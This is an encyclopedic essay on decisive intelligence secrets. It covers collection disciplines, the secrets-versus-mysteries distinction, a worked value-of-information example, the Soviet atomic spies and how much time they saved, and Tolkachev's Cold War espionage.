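# Decisive secrets obtained by spies, defectors and reconnaissance

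## Secrets, sources and what makes knowledge decisive

A decisive secret is a concealed fact whose discovery by an opponent changes the course of a war, a crisis or an arms race. It may be the design of a bomb, the number of missiles on a base or the date of an attack. Governments have learned some of these facts from foreign officials who copied documents or defected, and others from photographs taken by aircraft and satellites. They have also believed false information from these sources and disbelieved accurate warnings. Analysts have occasionally used material they already had to work out what a rival was hiding. How often stolen or photographed secrets changed the outcome is harder to determine than famous spy cases suggest.

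The organised search for such facts is called intelligence. *Wanted Definition of Intel* quotes a CIA definition that describes intelligence, in its simplest terms, as "knowledge and foreknowledge of the world around us", a prelude to decision and action. Omand (2005), in *Reflections on Secret Intelligence*, a lecture he gave after serving as Britain's first Security and Intelligence Coordinator, also ties intelligence to decisions. He says that intelligence reduces ignorance so that people can act better, and that secret intelligence does this with information that others want to keep hidden.

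### Collection, analysis and the channels

Collection means obtaining new information, and analysis means drawing conclusions from information already in hand. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists them as two of six steps. Officials plan what they want to know, collectors obtain it, and technicians decode, translate and sort it. Analysts then judge what it means, policymakers receive the result, and the services evaluate how well the process worked. Newly collected material is called raw intelligence because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. When analysts cannot settle a question, they may write an estimate, a formal judgement of what is probably true. A good analyst may see details in a photograph that others missed, but cannot see a building that was outside the frame.

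*What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six collection disciplines. Human intelligence comes from people, and was the main source until the technical advances of the mid- to late twentieth century. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted messages, radar emissions and the data that missiles transmit in flight. Imagery intelligence comes from cameras and radar, and makes up most of what people call reconnaissance, the observation of places and equipment from aircraft, satellites or the ground. Measurement and signature intelligence deals with a target's physical characteristics, and includes sampling the air for debris from a nuclear test. Open-source intelligence draws on newspapers, journals, broadcasts and commercial databases. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with maps and other information about places.

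Overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers do most of the collection from human sources, according to the same office. For clandestine collection, the CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* reserves the word "agent" for a person who spies on his or her own country, typically a foreigner working for the United States. The CIA employee who recruits and handles that person is a case officer. An agent in place stays in his or her post and keeps reporting from it. A defector leaves with whatever he or she remembers or can carry and, under the CIA's definition, works for the new country in exchange for asylum. A case officer can send an agent in place back for more documents, but a defector learns nothing more from the inside after leaving, so his or her knowledge gradually becomes outdated.

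Some sources are false. A double agent, in the CIA's usage, starts out with one service and goes over to a second, most often to feed the first disinformation or to spy on it. The International Spy Museum also calls double agents frequent conduits for disinformation in its *Language of Espionage*. A service can also prepare a double agent from the start by using a dangle, a person it puts in the way of foreign recruiters in the hope that they will recruit them. Either way, the side being spied on controls what the supposed source passes along. Nobody controls a fabricator, who invents reports for money, for asylum or to push a cause, so there is no enemy plan to find behind the lies.

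A genuine source has access, which a well-read outsider lacks. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for the US Defense Department edited by Mark Reagan, gives several definitions of access, including "the ability and opportunity to obtain knowledge of classified information". Someone who works in the building where secret papers are kept has no access if locks and guards stop him from reading them. Access can be first-hand, like that of a general who sat in a meeting, or second-hand, like that of a driver who overheard the general talking about it. A camera above a missile base also has access to whatever stands in the open.

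### Secrets and mysteries

Access to a source is useful only if someone there knows the answer. Nye (1996) explained this in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, given to a commission reviewing the American intelligence services. He had recently chaired the National Intelligence Council, which brings the agencies' estimates together. He described secrets as things you can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. Theft doesn't help with a mystery, because the people you would steal from don't know the answer either. For example, Boris Yeltsin himself did not know whether he would still be in power in a year. Omand credits the same distinction to R. V. Jones, who did much to build up British scientific intelligence in the Second World War.

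Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had already drawn much the same distinction in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He imagined an officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield at a precise location, with a longest runway of 10,000 feet, which is as close to plain fact as intelligence gets. He then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield. Somebody knows this for sure, but the officer is inferring it from the warplanes parked there, with perhaps 90 per cent confidence. Finally, he says that the owners will probably lengthen the runways and turn the airfield into a strategic base. This may be something "no man alive can know", because the owners may not yet have decided.

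Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of Nye's council, prefers the word puzzle for a question with a hidden answer. His Cold War examples, in *Risks and Riddles* in Smithsonian magazine, are how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were, how far they could travel and how accurate they were. The United States spent billions on satellites and other systems to find out. Puzzles are fairly stable, so a piece found late is usually still valuable. A mystery has no answer yet, because the outcome depends on how its many factors will interact. An analyst can only frame it, by identifying the factors that matter and judging from the past how they might combine.

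Treverton uses "mystery" more broadly than Nye would. He calls the September 2001 hijackers' plan a mystery until they boarded the aircraft, because too many other threat reports obscured the clues to it. By Nye's test the plan was a secret, since the hijackers knew it and a source among them could have revealed it. The number of reports made the analysts' work harder but did not change what there was to know. Nye's test is better for judging what a spy could have found out.

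A well-placed source can still help with a mystery by supplying secrets that bear on it. Someone close to Yeltsin might have reported on his health or his rivals' plans, and each report would have changed the odds without settling the question. A leader's intention becomes a secret once the leader has made a decision, such as signing an order to attack next Tuesday. Before then, a source can still report that the leader is wavering, which is sometimes very useful to know. Even a stolen order shows only what the leader had decided by the day it was stolen.

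Analysts may not know whether they are dealing with a hidden decision or one that has not yet been made. In March 1951 Kent's office judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year was "a serious possibility". Looking back, Kent could not tell which kind of Soviet decision the sentence had concerned. The phrase was also unclear about the odds. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had in mind anything from 80 to 20 against to 80 to 20 in favour.

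Nye thought that the share of mysteries had grown since the Cold War, and with it the importance of open sources. He compared clandestine reports to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw, and open sources to the picture on the box. He told the commission that open material might give 80 per cent of the solution to a mystery, while the clandestine share might be 90 per cent on North Korea and only 10 per cent on the environment. These were illustrative figures, not measurements. Treverton and Agrell, in *National Intelligence Systems*, describe a similar shift from too little information, most of it from secret sources, to too much, but say that secrets still matter.

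### Three kinds of secret

Competent outsiders can rediscover some secrets without a source. Nature works the same way in every country, so one team of engineers can find a workable design that another has already found. Kent took this for granted about the atomic bomb. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of his office, quotes him on the "dead certainty" that others would soon possess the bomb's technical secrets. Stealing such a secret saves a country time, money and wrong turnings, so the value of the atomic spies who passed bomb designs to Moscow depends on how much they saved. An outsider can learn from physics which designs would work, but not which of them a rival chose to build, or how many.

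Other secrets leave physical traces. Nobody could deduce from first principles that a factory stands in a particular valley, but it draws power and needs a road, and a missile regiment has launchers that are too big to hide easily. Cameras, intercepts and air samples can detect these traces. The owner can bury or camouflage the site, at some expense. Traces are useful only if someone collects them, and a foreign analyst cannot see launchers on a base that no aircraft has overflown.

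The hardest facts for an outsider to discover are contingent ones that may leave no trace within reach, such as the date of an attack, a hiding place or a leader's private fear. Several dates might have suited the attack equally well. The chosen one may be known to only a few people and written on one sheet of paper, and for weeks an outsider may see nothing that would have been different had another date been chosen. Such facts often begin to leak once people act on them, as when troops move up to the border or someone has to bring food to the man in hiding. A private fear is a borderline case. It is a secret because the leader knows it, but what he will do when frightened is a mystery, very close to Omand's own example of what dictators might do in circumstances yet to arise.

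Contingent facts can also invalidate an estimate based on engineering. Nye gave the example of Iran, whose own capabilities in the mid-1990s suggested that it would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon. Buying material or expertise on the black market from the collapsing Soviet Union could shorten that time drastically, and no amount of knowledge about Iranian laboratories would reveal whether Iran had made such a purchase.

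### The counterfactual test

Information is decisive if an important decision or outcome would probably have been different without it. This test compares what happened with what might have happened without the information, so it can yield arguments and rough probabilities but not proof. It is also stricter than the standard people usually apply when they praise good intelligence.

A fact can be badly needed without being secret. During the Falklands campaign, Omand recalls, British analysts searched frantically for information about the runway at Port Stanley, whose size was crucial to assessing what the Argentines could do. British taxpayers had paid for the extra hard-standing as a civil development project, but the details had never reached the defence intelligence database. A secret can also be true and useful without being decisive. A government may steal a genuine war plan and learn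 only that its forces are already in the right places. Its generals will worry less, but the forces would have stayed where they were without the plan. Nor does information have to be true to be decisive. An accurate warning that a cabinet ignores is not decisive, but a fabricated report is if it tips the cabinet into war.

A secret can change a decision without changing the outcome, as when a commander shifts his reserves on a spy's word and loses the battle anyway. If another channel would have brought the same fact six months later, the early report was decisive only for what happened in those six months. When a photograph and an agent reveal the same thing and either would have been enough, neither is decisive alone by this test, because the other would remain if one were removed, though the two together are decisive. In the case of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, an agent's documents bore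 on what the aerial photographs showed, and it is hard to divide the credit because the two sources may have needed each other.

Omand says that secret intelligence could rarely have been called the decisive factor in policy making at the top of government, although in his experience it led to better and sometimes much better outcomes. His remark carries some weight because he had been responsible for the accounts of the three British agencies and had no obvious motive to play down their influence. But it concerns policy, and he also describes intelligence guiding operations such as a counter-terrorist raid or the pursuit of a drugs shipment. In operations like these, a single report can decide where people go. Allied commanders in the Second World War sometimes rerouted Atlantic convoys because of one report.

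### One weapon, ten sites

Decision theorists use "the value of information" to mean the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, in the simplest setting they measure it as an expected gain in money.

Suppose a weapon is at one of ten equally likely sites and a commander can search only one. Her chance of finding it is 0.1. If a perfectly reliable source names the site, her chance rises by 0.9 to 1, so if finding the weapon is worth 100 million dollars to her, she should be willing to pay up to 90 million for the report. Even this report might not be decisive, because she had a one in ten chance of picking the right site without it.

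Without the report, cleverness does not help the commander locate the weapon. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives each site a weight equal to its starting probability multiplied by the probability that this evidence would have turned up if the weapon were there. Suppose the second probability is the same for every site, and call it q. Each of the ten sites then has a weight of 0.1 × q, the weights add up to q, and each site's new probability is 0.1q ÷ q, which is still 0.1 whatever the value of q. A thousand pages about the weapon's engine would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged for any reasoner, provided the pages would have read the same wherever the weapon stood.

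Evidence changes the figure only if it would be likelier at one site than at another. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a report or observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. In Omand's parable, adapted from Bertrand Russell, the chickens on a farm intercept a message showing that the farmer is ordering much more chicken food. He may have decided to feed them properly, or he may be fattening them for the kill. The intercept is genuine and secret, but it is about equally likely in either case. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the chickens must rely on what they already believed about farmers.

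Suppose an aircraft then photographs site 4 and finds fresh tracks of a heavy vehicle. If such tracks appear with probability 0.8 at the site that holds the weapon and 0.1 at an empty one, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, so these ambiguous tracks raise the commander's probability that the weapon is at site 4 from 0.1 to 8/17, or about 0.47.

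If the aircraft photographs all ten sites and only site 4 has tracks, the nine blanks are also evidence. If the weapon were at site 7, for example, the tracks at site 4 would have to be a coincidence, and the weapon would have to have left none at site 7. Assuming that tracks at one site have no bearing on tracks at another, the evidence favours site 4 over any other single site by (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 36 to 1. With nine other sites, the probability that the weapon is at site 4 is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8.

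The flight is worth less because nobody knows beforehand what the film will show. Photographing site 4 alone raises the commander's overall chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.17, because 83 times in 100 there will be no tracks and she will have to pick among the other nine sites at odds barely better than before. A published map might help her more. If the weapon can travel only by rail and just two of the sites have a line, her chance is 0.5 without a spy or an aircraft. Here a sharp analyst does do better than a dull one, by noticing what the map implies.

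Human sources are seldom perfectly reliable. If a source is equally likely to have seen the weapon or to be a fabricator who picks one of ten sites at random, searching the site he names succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. (Omand's summary of the rule omits the second product, the chance of being right by luck.) If the enemy controls the source and uses him to steer the search away, the chance falls to zero, which is worse than the one in ten from choosing a site at random. Greater certainty also takes much stronger evidence. In Kent's table of odds, "probable" stands for about 75 per cent and "almost certain" for about 93. Raising a site's probability from one in ten to 75 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27, while raising it to 93 per cent takes a ratio of about 120.

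The calculations also assume that the weapon stays in one place. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where investigating one part of the world may change what a competitor does. An owner who spots the aircraft can move the weapon overnight, and then the tracks at site 4 are evidence of where it used to be. The way he chose the site also affects the starting odds. If he always favours forest, or land that belongs to a trusted cousin, the ten sites were never equally likely, whereas if he chose by lot, analysts have no habit to exploit.

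## Bomb designs the atomic spies passed to Moscow

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists told their government that an atomic bomb was possible. They thought it would take about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium, and that Britain could produce this much in two or three years. Highly enriched uranium contains far more than the natural share of the rare isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. By October Soviet intelligence had a copy of the committee's findings, the MAUD report. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, names the source as John Cairncross, one of a group of well-placed British spies known as the Cambridge Five.

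Moscow did not act on the Cambridge material for almost a year. German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected the material was a trap because it seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after information about German bomb work had arrived by another route and the physicist Georgy Flyorov had written to him that nuclear papers had disappeared from American journals.

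Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, read the stolen MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He also learned from it that good physicists elsewhere had checked the idea and believed in it. But the report gave him little that his colleagues could not work out about how much material a bomb would need. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had already calculated in 1941 that it would take about 10 kilograms, close to the British figure of a little over 11, but the German invasion had stopped them from publishing. They had worked from an article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, who had used the same article for the calculation that led the British to set up their committee.

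### The spies and their material

For a couple of years, Moscow learned most of what it knew about the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, from sources in Britain, John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, told the Nuclear Museum in 2017. Soviet officers in the United States had failed to recruit any of Moscow's first targets. Then Britain sent a group of its scientists to join the project. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist who had been a communist student in Germany when the Nazis came to power.

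Fuchs saw more of the project than any other known spy. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, an article written at the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that Fuchs first worked on the theory of the control system for the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where he could attend technical meetings across its divisions. He told Moscow that plutonium, the other possible bomb material, has a high rate of spontaneous fission (many of its nuclei split on their own). A plutonium bomb therefore needed implosion, in which explosives around a core compress it. In June 1945 he described to Moscow in detail the implosion bomb that the Americans tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August.

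Theodore Hall, a junior scientist on the same bomb, was 19 when he decided to give its secrets to the Soviet Union. He used a different courier from Fuchs, so the FBI could not use the testimony of Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, against him. The public learned of Hall only in 1995, when the US government released Venona, its decrypted Soviet cables. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made models of the implosion lenses, the shaped explosive charges that focus the blast on the core. He also gave the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Gold led the FBI to him in 1950, after Fuchs confessed.

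The historians Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the Army technician Oscar Seborer. In 1955 a communist lawyer, Isidore Needleman, wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". He showed the slip to Jack Childs, a trusted comrade who was secretly an FBI informant, and then burned it. Seborer was already out of reach, having left the United States in 1951 and gone on to East Germany. The identification also rests on notes from Soviet intelligence archives, which describe a source at Los Alamos, code-named Godsend, who was one of three brothers in a spy ring. Seborer's family and career fit the description.

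Nobody has found out what Seborer passed. According to a 1947 Soviet message, the ring had hardly done any spying, although Klehr and Haynes think it may have served the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, before 1945. It is also unclear what George Koval, a GRU agent, passed. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched a GRU officer's New York apartment and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. The notes could have come from Koval, but Seborer had also worked at Oak Ridge.

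In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Seborer's knowledge had probably surpassed that of the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr found no support for this in the laboratory's files. Seborer's group worked on the circuit that fired the detonators, and the laboratory's rules allowed technicians to see only what their jobs required. Seborer would have known nothing about producing plutonium and little or nothing about weapons physics. Carr judges that what Seborer could have stolen was about as valuable as what Greenglass stole, and that both were minor compared with Fuchs's reports.

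The Army's security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they did not catch a single spy there.

### How Kurchatov and Beria used the reports

Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists that the reports existed. Instead, he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. The physicists then did the research themselves. Many assumed that another Soviet group had worked on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

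The reports had much less effect on the size of the project. In May 1945, when Soviet leaders already knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device around 10 July, and the test took place on 16 July. Despite four years of stolen documents, Stalin did not make the bomb a priority until the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August, he signed the decree that turned a laboratory project into a crash programme.

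Once the programme had money and labour, the stolen design became far more useful. Khariton, who became head of the new Soviet weapons laboratory in 1946, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. Fear probably played a part as well, since the failure of an original design would have been very hard to explain to Beria. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had listed their punishments in case the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

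Copying still took a great deal of work. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton and his colleagues checked everything themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. They could also use the description to check their own results. Beria trusted neither the spies nor the scientists. One of the Soviet observers the Americans had invited to their 1946 nuclear tests in the Pacific also attended the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up to ask him whether it looked like what he had seen in 1946. The bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT.

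### How much time the spies saved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians argued bitterly about who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. Former intelligence officers claimed much of it, and physicists who had believed for forty years that they had done the work themselves learned how much their leaders had known. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the claim that the intelligence services rather than the physicists were responsible for the first bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), a published lecture by the same two men, pointed to the nuclear physics that Soviet scientists had done before 1941. Yet Carr quotes Khariton as writing that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and Khariton even suggested a medal. He had copied the design, so he knew better than most what it was worth, and he had no professional reason to flatter the intelligence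 services.

Few people have estimated how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) put it at about two years for all the spies together, "according to some estimates", but didn't show how the figure was reached. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum only that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid the work. He adds that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the details themselves.

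In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. That year Khariton and a colleague, searching defeated Germany, found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in 1946 in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked in some way for the Soviet bomb project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

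Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most. The schedule supports his conclusion. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but the reactor that made the plutonium did not start until June 1948 and then had problems. This is good evidence of what delayed a project that already had the American design, but it doesn't establish what would have delayed the project without that design.

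A country can test a bomb only once it has both a design and enough material, so the earliest possible test date is whichever comes later. Suppose that Soviet plutonium would have been ready in the middle of 1949 with or without the spies. The stolen design then saved no time if Khariton's team could have finished its own in 1948, but saved two years if the team would have needed until 1951. Any help Fuchs gave with reactors or enrichment would also have made the material available sooner.

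On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested an improved bomb that Khariton's team had designed itself, with a yield of 38 kilotons, nearly twice that of the copy. The date gives some idea of how late the first Soviet bomb might have been without the plans from the spies. It is an imperfect guide, because the team had learned from building the copy but had also spent years on it that it might have spent on its own design.

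Even if the Soviets had failed to design an implosion bomb, they could probably have had a gun-type bomb within a few years of 1949, unless their uranium enrichment plants depended heavily on stolen information. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another and is much easier to design than an implosion bomb. Holloway says that the Soviets would have tested one first if they had had the uranium, but they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

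In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that another country would need five years to build a bomb, which points to 1951. They did not allow for espionage. They also did not allow for Stalin's readiness to deprive the rest of the economy of resources, so 1951 may be too late a date for the Soviet Union even without spying. Together, these clues make it plausible that espionage saved up to about two years, and very unlikely that it saved ten.

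Even two years could have mattered. In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed it. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that supporters of the weapon won by arguing that the Soviet Union, having tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected, might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. Without a Soviet test in 1949, that argument would have been much weaker. The spies may therefore have hastened an American decision that Moscow did not want.

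### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of light nuclei, and can be far more powerful. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an account of the "Classical Super", the design Edward Teller had promoted at Los Alamos. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information, but the other group, which was led by the physicist Igor Tamm and included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not.

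Sakharov, who did not have the documents, soon thought of alternating layers of fusion fuel and heavy fissile material, an arrangement that became known as the layer cake. It somewhat resembled another of Teller's ideas, but Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence played a role in it. The Soviets tested it in August 1953 and obtained a yield of about 400 kilotons. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to make a practical weapon from the American scheme, and failed. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because Tamm's group began by checking Zeldovich's calculations and so learned of the American idea indirectly, though they learned from those checks that it would not work.

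Bethe had predicted this in May 1952, when he told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the early American programme had turned out to be wrong, so Russians who followed Fuchs would fail in the same way. Teller disagreed. He thought physicists could get from the early ideas to the successful design he and Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951, and he feared that Fuchs had given away radiation implosion, a central principle of that design.

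Russian archives later supported Teller's view that there had been a leak and Bethe's view that it had little value. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov studied the papers and established that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, but that Soviet scientists did not see its use. Teller and Ulam did not see it until 1951 either, so Fuchs could not have told Moscow why the idea was important.

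The Soviets found their own version of the Teller-Ulam design in 1954 and tested it in November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 megatons. Shortly before the test, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leadership about the new principle. They did not know whether the Americans had it, but thought they probably did because American explosions were so large. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviets had not stolen the idea. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, in Physics Today, argues that work on their earlier "layer cake" design was probably crucial in leading them to the later one.

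Intelligence still affected the pace of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs's reports first drew Soviet attention to the weapon, and physicists could study all the stolen ideas. Yet when Soviet weapons scientists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in 1949, Beria did not act. He asked for draft decrees only after Truman had announced the American programme, and Stalin signed them within the month.

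### Rediscovering the design

The hydrogen bomb suggests that Soviet physicists could have designed an atomic bomb unaided, but able physicists can also fail to work out what a bomb requires. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German bomb project, was still unclear about how much material a bomb needed when he heard the news of Hiroshima. Historians disagree about whether he had miscalculated, had never tried hard or was hiding what he knew. Whatever the reason, the German project never established the amount during the war, though in principle anyone could calculate it.

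In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records.

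They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because they might have learned from a weapons designer's expression that they were on the right track. They chose an implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, although they could have finished a gun-type design much sooner. Critics at the laboratory said that a real government might care more about quick results.

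The final design was ready by the end of 1966, after about three man-years of work. Nobody built it, but experienced designers at Livermore judged that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. Dobson and Selden considered the design credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without testing.

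James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, did not think just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also came nowhere near making a weapon. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein stresses that a paper design is little work compared with producing the material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without dying. By the experiment's own estimate, plants to produce the plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and another $10 million a year to run.

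Frank also doubted that a spy could carry the atomic secret abroad on a few sheets of paper, as many Americans had believed after the war. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to transfer. Khariton's team had acquired that understanding by repeating the work.

Dobson and Selden had an important advantage over Khariton because they could draw on two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and they knew from the start that implosion worked. When Fuchs reported plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission, Soviet physicists had no plutonium on which to measure it. They could have measured the rate themselves once they had made some, and would then have learned that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. Fuchs's report let them plan for this before their first reactor was running.

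## Weapons designs and war plans from agents in place

In the later Cold War, the United States relied heavily on agents in place to learn about Soviet-bloc weapons designs and war plans. Nobody abroad can measure a radar that exists only as drawings in a Moscow institute, as physicists in any country can measure the behavior of plutonium. Two of the most productive agents were Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, and Ryszard Kuklinski, a colonel on the Polish General Staff.

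American satellites could count the fighters on a Soviet airfield, and listening stations could record the pulses from a fighter's radar. But the pulses show little of how the radar processes the echoes, which matters most when the radar is looking down. The ground returns a much stronger echo than a low-flying aircraft, so the radar has to pick out the aircraft by the frequency shift its motion causes. The radar's designers choose which shifts to filter out as ground, and a pilot who knows their choice can sometimes fly so that the radar discards his echo too. The design papers show which shifts they chose, and may also cover radars not yet built and tests in which engineers recorded what went wrong.

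David Hoffman, who wrote *The Billion Dollar Spy* (2015) about Tolkachev, says in The Journal's *The story of the most important Cold War spy* that Americans had disagreed about whether Soviet fighters could detect and shoot down targets below them. Tolkachev's papers settled the question. They did not show what Soviet leaders meant to do with their aircraft. In The Washington Post's *How a 'billion dollar spy' stole Soviet secrets* (2015), Hoffman quotes George Tenet, a later CIA director, who thought such intentions had always been harder to find out than the number of aircraft.

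### Tolkachev's approaches to the CIA

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to an American car at a Moscow petrol station and left a note on the seat. By chance he had approached the CIA's chief in the city. Headquarters refused to let the chief reply, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, often used dangles (fake volunteers) to identify CIA officers and expel them. Tolkachev tried three more times by May, banging on the car the last time, and got no answer. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) bases this account on CIA files that remain classified.

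In December Tolkachev gave an American at a market a letter with two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters found the pages very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and refused again. This test made some sense because the KGB would hardly let a fake volunteer give away something that badly hurt Soviet defences, so a gravely damaging report was much more likely to come from a genuine source. But Tolkachev could not pass the test without giving his best secrets to strangers who might mishandle them.

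Then the Pentagon, by coincidence, told the CIA how much it wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics. In February 1978 Tolkachev approached the new CIA chief, Gardner Hathaway, with a note giving all but two digits of his telephone number. Tolkachev then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood showing the missing digits, and Hathaway's wife drove past and wrote them down. On 1 March Tolkachev handed over eleven more pages, this time with his name and address, and wrote that he would give up if nobody answered. A Russian-speaking case officer, John Guilsher, reached him by telephone four days later.

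CIA headquarters still wanted more proof before anyone met Tolkachev. In September he posted three innocent-looking letters with intelligence in invisible writing on the back. Someone, presumably a Soviet censor, opened all three but missed the invisible writing. The intelligence convinced senior CIA managers. On New Year's Day 1979, Guilsher met Tolkachev for a forty-minute walk and came away with 91 pages of formulas, diagrams and specifications.

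### Copying documents in the lunch hour

Tolkachev's institute let its staff borrow secret documents from the library if they returned them the same day. The CIA gave him a camera the size of a matchbox, but he could not hold it steady and almost all the film was unreadable. He asked for an ordinary 35-millimetre camera instead. He clamped a Pentax to the back of a chair and photographed documents at home over lunch, while his wife was at work and his son was at school. At two meetings in late 1979 he delivered more than 150 rolls of excellent quality.

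That December the institute began keeping borrowers' building passes until they returned their documents, so Tolkachev could no longer take papers home. He photographed them in the men's toilet until February, when the institute dropped the rule because women on the staff complained that they could not shop at lunchtime. In June 1980 he handed Guilsher 179 rolls of film at a single meeting.

To answer the CIA's questions, Tolkachev borrowed papers far outside his own job from other departments and institutes. The library recorded every loan on a card, so CIA technicians forged a clean one for him to put in its place. They also tried to copy his pass, but took a long time to get the colour of the cover right, and by the end of 1982 the institute had changed its passes. His output fell. In January 1985 he gave the CIA film of documents on fighters for the 1990s, but he had taken the pictures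 on a cloudy day and none came out.

The KGB arrested Tolkachev later that year, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard betrayed him. The CIA had prepared Howard to handle Tolkachev and then dismissed him. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name.

### What the US Air Force changed

The Air Force checked Tolkachev's papers. In *Verifying Tolkachev*, Keeler, a physicist, recalls working for several months with an Air Force officer who taught physics and electrical engineering and had an electronic warfare laboratory at his home. The officer sometimes built equipment from the stolen blueprints, with armed guards around the house. He could then take his conclusions to the head of Air Force procurement and change a contract already under way. If a contractor was adding more improvements than the Soviet equipment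 called for, the officer cut them back.

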